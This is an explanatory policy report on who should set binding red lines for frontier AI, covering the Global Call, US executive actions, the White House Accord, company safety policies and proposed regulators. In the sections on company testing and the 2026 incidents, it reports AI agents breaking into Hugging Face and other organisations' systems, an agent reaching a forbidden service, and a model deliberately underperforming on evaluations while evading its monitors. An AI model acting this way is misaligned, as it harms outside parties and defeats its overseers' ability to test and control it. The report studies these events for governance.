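# Independent expert bodies that set binding red lines for frontier AI: who should be involved and how to staff them

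## What a red line for AI is and who sets one today

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today's frontier models write software, work on scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX), and these frontier developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release. Many scientists and former heads of state, and some of the companies' own staff, want governments to take over part of that decision. One proposal would create a government-backed technical body with the power to set safety limits, or red lines, that every frontier developer must obey. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has no such body.

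### Red lines, thresholds and safeguards

A red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on what people may do with it, that nobody may cross whatever the benefit. Under most safety rules, a regulator weighs harm against usefulness and tolerates some harm. A red line rules out that weighing in advance, so it suits only harms so grave that no benefit could plausibly make up for them. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter of September 2025, use much the same definition and sort their examples into limits on how people use AI and limits on how AI systems behave.

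One proposed limit on use would bar states from delegating the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or critical command decisions, to an AI system. The American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Generals and ministers are the people who could break this limit. A body that regulates AI companies could do little to stop them, because an army might give launch authority to a model that had passed every safety test.

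Self-replication is an example of a limit on behaviour. The organisers would prohibit companies from developing or deploying a system capable of copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human permission. Because the developer is responsible for complying, a technical body could oversee this limit. The word "capable" makes the prohibition strict. A company may well train a model that could copy itself to another computer but has never tried to. That company would have broken this rule during training, perhaps before anyone had tested for the ability, even though it would have complied with a rule that forbade only the act of copying.

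A capability threshold is a measured level of ability, such as a success rate on a set of cyberattack tasks, at which a stated duty or prohibition begins. Often the duty is to add safeguards, which are measures that keep an ability from doing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type, restricting access, and protecting the model's files from theft. A model above a threshold can therefore still be fit for release if its safeguards work. Some legislators use a cruder trigger, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which the European Union's AI Act sets at 10²⁵. A developer knows that number before training starts. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk", since developers can make training more efficient or add abilities afterwards with little extra computation.

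A limit is binding if the state can legally enforce it against a developer that has not agreed to it. Under this definition, company safety policies, which the companies can rewrite, are not binding, and neither are any of the 2026 agreements between the US government and the AI companies.

### Four jobs behind every red line

People who talk about "setting a red line" usually treat four jobs as one: deciding how much risk is acceptable, turning that decision into a threshold, testing models against the threshold, and enforcing the result.

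Suppose a government wants to stop models from copying themselves without permission. Its legislators might decide to tolerate no realistic chance of a model running outside its developer's control. Engineers would then need a threshold, and might count a model as capable of self-copying if, in more than 1% of tests, it copies its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) to an outside server and starts them running there. A laboratory would have to build and run the tests. Someone with legal power would have to block the release of a model that exceeded the threshold, and defend the decision in court. The 1% figure is invented, but a real rule needs some figure, and whoever picks it decides how closely the rule follows the legislators' intention.

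These jobs call for different people. How much risk the public should bear for a useful technology is a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority. Placing a threshold takes deep knowledge of how models behave, and it can be hard even when everyone agrees on the danger. In December 2025 The Future Society, a non-profit that helped to organise the Global Call, gathered 76 experts from 16 countries in London for a closed discussion of red lines. Its summary, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, lists seven domains of unacceptable risk that participants discussed, from biological weapons to the manipulation of children. On self-improvement, though, participants pointed out that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems. Any red line would have to allow some existing practices and prohibit others, and the choice of where to draw it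 would look arbitrary.

In other industries, one public agency may do several of these jobs. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) uses cars as a comparison, for which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. For frontier AI, the jobs are split among different organizations, and the companies do most of them.

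AI companies decide how much risk to accept. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading developers promised to set out thresholds at which they would treat a severe risk as intolerable, and several have since published safety policies that do so. Under that promise, the companies both judge the risk and choose the thresholds. Governments have taken over part of this role. The European Union and some US states have laws that bind developers, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, now sets one threshold for cyberattack ability.

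Developers test their own models and hire outside firms to do so as well. Two government centres, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also conduct pre-release evaluations of models' dangerous abilities and safeguards. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All of this testing depends on the developers' consent. They can restrict what the outside firms see and can drop their evaluations altogether, as the Associated Press pointed out.

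The gap is widest in enforcement. UK AISI has no power to block a model, and an American developer that crosses a line in its own policy answers mainly to itself. The US government did use an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in 2026. But De Mooy notes that it acted without published criteria, so nobody outside government could say what limit it was enforcing.

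### The Global Call

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which favoured domestic regulation and international cooperation to enforce red lines. Eighteen months later, during the United Nations General Assembly, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the Global Call, the open letter that made the idea widely known. Its signatories urged governments to agree internationally on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make sure that the lines were operational and had "robust enforcement mechanisms".

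More than 200 people and over 70 organisations had signed at the launch, according to *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025). The organisers now count more than 300 people and 90 organisations, with 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (the highest honour in computer science) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and senior staff at companies the limits would bind: OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

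Jackson observed that the chief executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each signed earlier appeals about AI risk but not this one, and that the difference was its demand for binding rules.

The breadth of support is easy to overrate, because the organisers endorse no particular red line. They offer examples and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Someone who signs probably wants limits to exist but may disagree with other signatories about where to put them. The organisers are more specific about enforcement, for which they foresee a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems and punish violations, and an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that checks compliance.

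By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the agreement the signatories had asked for, and one seems very unlikely before the year ends. The organisers' account of progress to mid-year lists talks with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in five countries, but no agreement among states. The organisers had also outlined a more modest outcome for 2026, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers opening them. There is no public sign of either.

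American policy is one reason. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records that Michael Kratsios, who led the American case there, spoke of "the rejection of global governance" and invited other countries to build on American technology. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which lets the two governments talk once something has gone wrong but does not limit any model.

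### The June 2026 executive order

In the United States, the administration's main instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It is a reduced version of an earlier draft. According to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

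The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, has two provisions on frontier models. Under the first, agencies build a classified process for measuring AI models' skill at cyberattack and related tasks, and the NSA director, after consulting other officials, determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the second, agencies design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

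The 30-day period comes before the planned release to those trusted partners. The order sets no waiting period before public release, though accounts of it often suggest one by describing the period as 30 days before release in general. It also has no provision for a model that alarms the reviewers, and a closing clause bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The government therefore sets the threshold and does some of the testing, both for cyber abilities only, and the company still decides whether to release the model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or copy itself across the internet, would fall under the order only if it also scored high enough on the cyber tests.

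BGR judged a voluntary framework "a workable starting point". The framework was due in early August. On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to discuss it, with no plan to publish the details, as SiliconANGLE reported in *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). But smaller developers were unhappy about a rulebook they could not read, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

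There is a case for keeping some of it closed, since publishing a set of cyberattack tests would help attackers and let developers train their models specifically to pass them. De Mooy accepts that the methods may stay classified but argues that the thresholds need not be. She points out that the American government has for decades published the encryption strength or computing performance at which its export-control rules require a licence, while keeping its own assessment methods secret. She also faults the order for lacking a default rule for when reviewers miss their deadline. In that case, she would have the model released unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model this year, it limited access to a restricted group for two weeks, and by her account nobody outside the process could tell when the review period had started or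 what would have justified extending it.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Events over the summer turned this specialist question into front-page news. In July OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. An Anthropic engineer resigned with a public warning about the technology. Amodei called for a slower pace of development, with support from Altman and Musk, and on 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns.

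The next day Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord. The companies promised to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and each set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It had no enforcement mechanism, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, although the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

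The closest the Accord comes to a red line is a promise to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. This limit on behaviour is relevant after July, but testing it would require deciding whose intention counts and how often a model may fail, and the Accord leaves those decisions to the companies. An auditor under this arrangement can check whether a company follows its own controls, but no public authority is responsible for judging whether those controls are strict enough.

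On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Clayton is a lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission with no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

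The Force is a coordinating committee. Trump tasked it with keeping the United States ahead in AI while protecting the interests of Americans, but nothing in his announcement gave it power over the release of a model. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, according to the Financial Express in *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so the report is due about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. A separate task force at the Justice Department is the department's main contact with the Force. Its founding memorandum, which Bracewell describes in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), mainly concerns misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. It also gives the task force a say on new legislation, with instructions to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

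In early November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the Accord. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance by the same date. Because the standards are internal, two companies could both meet the January deadline with quite different rules about what their models must never do.

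## Whether company experts are enough

The White House Accord leaves each company to write its own internal standards. That makes sense if the companies' experts are best placed to set limits, and in some ways they are. They trained the models, they work with versions the public never sees, and their employers own the computers that serious testing requires. They can also change a limit within days of learning something new.

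### What company staff can do

OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates these advantages. To measure a dangerous ability, a tester has to draw out the most a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, staff therefore test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. An outsider with an ordinary account tests a model trained to refuse, and will probably underestimate what it could do for someone who had removed that training.

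Experience also helps a tester notice when a test no longer works. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), staff worried that the model's training data may have included those flaws, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. They also had human experts assess Astra's work against a well-protected browser and operating system. A regulator who had only the ExploitBench score would have had much less evidence to base a decision on.

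OpenAI also moved quickly. The worrying results came in over a few days in early August. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the highest danger level in its policy. It was already pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The US government, by comparison, had given itself two months to design a voluntary framework.

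Some problems can be found only by people with inside access. OpenAI's monitors check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, for signs of trouble. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra had more control over this reasoning than its predecessor did. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors catching it. This was awkward to publish on release day, and nobody without access to the model's reasoning and the monitors could have found it. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

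### How concentrated the expertise is

Most AI experts and computing power are in industry, though the usual figures should be read with care. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, takes its figures on new doctorates from the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey. Of the people who finished AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024, about 63% (288 people) went to companies, 32% (145) to universities and 2% (nine) to government.

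The number entering industry has barely changed since 2022, when it was 280, while the number staying in universities has risen from 79 to 145, so industry's share has fallen. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, puts that share at "nearly 70 percent", which is higher than the 2024 figure, but doesn't name a source.

Companies build most notable AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, counted 95 notable models in 2025. Stanford HAI reports from Epoch AI's data that companies built 87 of them (91.6%), universities built one, and five were joint projects. Epoch AI picks these models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the percentage doesn't cover every model trained that year. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95.

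The figure for computing power is the weakest of the three. Hatheway writes that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, but again names no source. Stanford HAI attribute the growth in capacity to the large cloud companies' new data centres and to demand for training and running frontier models. A high private share is therefore plausible, but the 80% figure should not go into a statute or a budget until someone has found its source.

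These figures don't show how many people can competently test a frontier model, which is what a regulator needs to know. Hatheway believes that most of these people work for the developers, and she is probably right, but a regulator would need only a minority of them. Hiring 50 new PhDs in a year would take about a third of those who now go to universities, or more than five times as many as government hired in 2024. That would be hard but does not look impossible.

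### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Experts can tell a company where the danger lies, but the company still has to decide whether to stop there. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its position on whether it would.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of ability and matched each with the safety and security measures needed to keep risk acceptable. Under the first version, if those measures fell behind, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the clause quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic kept the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which it called "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without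 adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without the earlier unconditional promise. Anthropic (2026) described the policy as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems" and promised more openness about how it makes decisions. Wallsten (2026) writes in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* that Anthropic would now delay development only if it was ahead of its rivals and also judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. The policy therefore no longer obliges Anthropic to delay a model it considers dangerous if a rival is ahead.

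Anthropic's stated reason was competition, and the argument has some force. If one cautious company stops while the others carry on, the world faces much the same danger and that company loses its influence over what happens next. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But it concedes that people could easily have thought the policy bound Anthropic, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied on the forum LessWrong, where the piece was also posted, that Anthropic employees had explicitly said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with honesty but concluded that it was "basically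 giving up on hard commitments".

The competitive argument is a better argument for binding limits than against them. It concerns what rivals would do, and would apply even if Anthropic's engineers were as worried about their models as before. A rule that bound every American developer would remove much of the competitive pressure, because a company that stopped at the limit would know its domestic rivals had to stop there too. Some pressure would remain because the rule would not bind Chinese developers.

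### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI kept its threshold, and in 2026 one of its models crossed it. The consequences had changed along the way.

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) scored models from "low" to "critical" in each area of risk, before and after adding safeguards. It would continue developing a model only if the score with safeguards was "high" or below, and release it only if that score was "medium" or below. In cybersecurity, a "medium" model might, for example, let attackers do certain key tasks more than twice as fast. A "critical" one could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help, or, given only a general instruction, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

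The 2025 version made the Critical level easier to reach. A model now qualified if it could do this "in many hardened real-world critical systems". But OpenAI also dropped the requirement for a particular score after safeguards. At Critical, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. It could then release the model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without them, provided it said so publicly and remained more protective than the rival.

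On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. It began releasing the model two days later. Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced cyber work, and a small group of testers got fuller access. A programme for defenders was to come later.

OpenAI's case for release rested mainly on its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test that tempted the models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving an assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. The company added monitors that can stop a task partway through. It also argued, with some merit, that defenders need such models to find flaws before attackers do. In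 November OpenAI released a second Critical-rated model, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted customers, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's claim that its researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

OpenAI deserves some credit for applying a label that invited scrutiny and for delaying its own product. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. But it did not fully "halt further development", since smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls. Whether this complied with the policy depends on when OpenAI's standards for Critical models counted as "specified", which OpenAI itself decided.

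OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later the company approved Astra under the old framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of its practices, but there is no public sign of a revised framework.

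Astra's release makes more sense if Critical is a capability threshold rather than a red line. Someone still has to decide how good the safeguards must be. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that the model failed to refuse about one in twelve of those hostile requests, though other layers of protection remained. OpenAI's engineers can measure that rate better than anyone, but measuring it does not settle whether the public should accept it.

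### What the 2026 incidents revealed

The summer's incidents happened while companies were testing and training their own models, where their expertise should matter most. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It later added that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the break-in. This implies that OpenAI protected its customers' use of the models better than its own tests.

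Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported. Its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, so more than three months may have passed before the public heard about the earliest of them. On 20 September, after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its controls, an agent in one of its training runs again reached an outside service it was not supposed to use, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run.

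These companies understood their models better than any outsider did, and they still misjudged where the models could do harm. A limit that applied only from the day of release would not have covered any of these incidents. A public body might not have run the tests more safely, because it would need the same dangerous models and the same kind of isolated computers. OpenAI has promised to recommend security controls to the outside groups that test its models, which suggests that it also sees a risk in outside testing.

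METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, published an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. It reconstructed much of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, which nobody could have done from public information. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal the answers.

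But an investigation like this begins only after someone has noticed an incident, and it depends on the records that the company kept and handed over. One breach, however well documented, cannot show how many others went unnoticed. More generally, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant outside assessors access under private contracts and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they do not think either of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, even good outside assessors have to take some of what the company says on trust.

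The broader record of self-regulation is not encouraging either. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, graded seven leading developers in 2025. The best overall grade was a C+, and no company got above a D for planning against existential risks, which threaten humanity as a whole. The grades partly reflect the institute's own views about what companies should do. Wallsten also cites an early study of companies' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, which found that some companies had kept their promises much better than others. He calls the evidence for relying mainly on self-governance "thin".

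### How a regulator can come to serve the industry

A public body would not automatically do better, because regulators can come to serve the firms they regulate, a problem known as regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith, through the information a regulator receives, the people it employs, the money it depends on and the outlook it shares with the industry.

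Information is probably the most important of these in AI. A regulator that sees only the test results a developer chooses to share will tend to judge the risks as the developer does. Suppose a company runs ten versions of an evaluation and submits the three most reassuring. An official could read all three carefully, find no errors and still reach the wrong conclusion. Developers now publish so little about how they train their models that an official would struggle to find out what was missing.

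If most people who understand frontier models work for developers, a regulator will hire some of its experts from those companies, and some of them will later want to return. An official who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to avoid a fight with it. Hiring only people who have never worked in industry would remove this temptation, but it could leave the regulator more dependent on the companies to explain their own systems.

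Money can have a similar effect on the outside testers that a regulator might rely on. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from the companies it works with, and that university researchers often need corporate partnerships for enough computing power. She argues that this affects which questions researchers ask. Testers can also do little without access to the companies' models, so their dependence can matter even if no one threatens them.

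Shared outlook is the hardest to measure. Officials who spend their working lives with a company's engineers may come to regard the industry's usual level of risk as normal. In May 2026, when the White House was considering a working group of executives and officials to design the review of new models, Hatheway objected that the companies would be helping to design their own oversight. She also pointed out that the Commerce Department's testing centre, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. That phrase is weak evidence of a shared outlook, because a testing centre has to talk to the companies it tests and can still judge them harshly.

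Research on capture in AI policy is at an early stage. Wallsten summarises a 2025 paper by Steven Callander, who models the regulation of a new industry as a race. Policymakers need time to learn enough to regulate well, but meanwhile the industry gains political power that it can use to shape the rules. Waiting may therefore leave policymakers better informed but less able to act. The model does not establish that AI companies have captured anyone, and so few AI regulators exist that there is little record to examine.

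The risk of regulatory capture is a poor reason to leave the decision with the companies. People worry that a captured regulator would give developers too much influence over their own limits, but letting developers set those limits themselves gives them full control.

### Whether outsiders would set worse limits

A better argument for company control is that people who have never worked in a frontier lab would set bad limits. For example, an outside body might reasonably have based a limit on ExploitBench scores, and then had to decide whether Astra's 100% reflected real ability or answers it had seen in training. A wrong decision could block a useful model or allow a dangerous one. Wallsten worries that a mistaken rule could do lasting damage, because investment and talent adapt to it and make it harder to undo. He doubts that anyone yet understands AI development well enough to know what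 to regulate.

That doubt also applies to the companies. OpenAI described its thresholds in 2023 as "speculative", rewrote them sixteen months later, and by August 2026 was rewriting them again. Its staff were guessing, though with better information than outsiders had, and their main advantage was that they could find out sooner when a guess was wrong.

People can also have lab experience without being on a lab's payroll. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI before he turned to auditing. One side of the argument thinks company staff might set different limits from outsiders because they know more, and the other thinks it is because they have more to lose. Former staff have most of the knowledge and, if they have sold their shares and do not plan to return, much less to lose.

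Researchers could use that difference in an experiment. They could describe the same hypothetical model to current staff, former staff and outside specialists, and ask each group at what level of ability, and with what safeguards, its developer should have to stop. If current and former staff agreed with each other but not with the outsiders, the more likely explanation would be a difference in knowledge. If former staff agreed with the outsiders instead, one would suspect that the companies' interests were influencing current staff. The comparison would be imperfect because people who leave a company over safety are not typical of its staff, so the researchers would need to find people who had left for other reasons.

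Changes to the companies' policies are another source of evidence. Researchers could list every change to a threshold, note whether it made the limit stricter or looser, and check whether it followed a technical discovery or came when a model was about to exceed the limit. The evidence so far is mixed, and it comes from only two companies, which is too few to support a conclusion. OpenAI's 2025 revision made the Critical level easier to reach but the conditions for release vaguer, and Anthropic's 2026 revision loosened a commitment because of competition.

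The most direct test would have a company and an outside team assess the same unreleased model with equal access, each recording its verdict before seeing the other's. Researchers could then compare both sets of verdicts, over several models, with what happened after release. The case for relying on the companies would be much stronger than it is now if the outsiders repeatedly missed dangers that company staff had caught, and much weaker if the companies' verdicts became more lenient as a launch date approached. The four groups named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began working inside the company in November 2026 and could start to collect this evidence if they can publish their disagreements with OpenAI.

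## The bodies that have been proposed

The four groups now working inside OpenAI have no legal power over it, so the company can release a model even if they conclude that it is too dangerous to release. Between June and October 2026, executives, campaigners, law professors and scientists proposed outside bodies with more authority, although they disagree about how much more.

Three of the plans came from AI companies. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June, would have Congress build up CAISSI and require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published eight days later, proposed legal duties for developers. Amodei explained the reasoning behind it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He thinks frontier models now resemble aeroplanes, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed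 or operated, so he wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In July Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that polices American stockbrokers.

The other plans came from outside the industry. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which sets out a federal regulator with powers over training as well as release. In September two law professors reached opposite conclusions within a week of each other. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, called for a new federal commission, while Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argued for an independent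 board like those that write accounting rules. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wanted an agency like the ones for nuclear power and aviation, and would make it a crime to release a model without the agency's certificate (Khanna, 2026). In October about 400 scientists asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

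The table compares these plans. A dash marks a point with no settled answer.

| Proposal | Who sets the limit | Who tests | Can it block a release? | Who pays | Who sits on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developers, under federal standards | CAISSI, plus certified outside assessors | No, it can only recommend changes | Congress funds CAISSI | Government staff under a director who reports to a cabinet member |
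| Anthropic | Congress names the risks; developers write their own thresholds | Developers and an independent evaluator | Yes, on listed grounds and perhaps only through a court | Government or a pooled industry fund, for the evaluators | A government agency |
| Hassabis | The Standards Body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Not at first; later, models would have to pass | Mostly industry | A board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
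| ARI | A federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Yes, and it could also halt training | Government; developers' fees pay any private examiners | Government officials |
| Sunstein | The commission | — | By emergency order; licensing is undecided | Perhaps AI companies | Five members, one of them the chair |
| Gadinis | The standards board | Independent auditors | Only if a government gives its standards legal force | In accounting, a separate foundation | In accounting, full-time members without company ties |
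| Khanna | A new federal agency | Auditors inside every frontier developer | Yes, by refusing a certificate | — | — |
| Scientists' letter | An international body, for containment only | — | It would have no legal power of its own at the start | — | — |

### Whether the body could stop a release

OpenAI has proposed an evaluator, CAISSI, that could not block a model's release. Once CAISSI had enough skilled staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISSI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and then recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISSI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

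Publication would put some pressure on a company. A developer that ignored a public warning from government testers would look reckless if its model then caused harm, and OpenAI wants the law to keep developers liable for severe harm. But if these rules had applied when OpenAI released Astra, CAISSI might have judged that refusing 91.5% of hostile requests was not good enough, and OpenAI could have published that judgement, explained why it disagreed, and released the model the same day.

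*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, examines each provision of the plan and asks what Congress would have to build to make it work. Khan points out that, because of the deadline, the evaluation would constrain developers only if CAISSI could keep pace with every frontier release. A government could weaken the system without repealing it by leaving CAISSI short of staff and letting the deadlines pass.

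Khan also found that much of the plan depends on definitions and measurements that do not exist yet. OpenAI attaches evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability to "severe risk" without defining it. Developers would also have to report any "critical safety incident", which reminds Khan of a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. There is also no agreed way to measure loss of control, or progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI would have CAISSI develop the measurements later, together with the companies it would be measuring.

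Her most practical warning is that state laws could disappear long before their federal replacement works. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a federal framework is in place. If Congress did both in one statute, it could cancel California's law, which is already in force, immediately, while CAISSI might need years to develop its tests. Anthropic would avoid most of this problem by having Congress leave state laws alone unless the federal rules were at least as strict as the strictest measures in its framework. ARI would let compliance with a federal rule count as compliance with a state one, but only where the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective.

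Amodei disagrees with OpenAI about blocking releases. He wants governments to be able to stop or reverse a release if a model presents unacceptable risks in one of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic is more tentative in its framework, where it offers legislators several options and suggests that they could begin with a light version.

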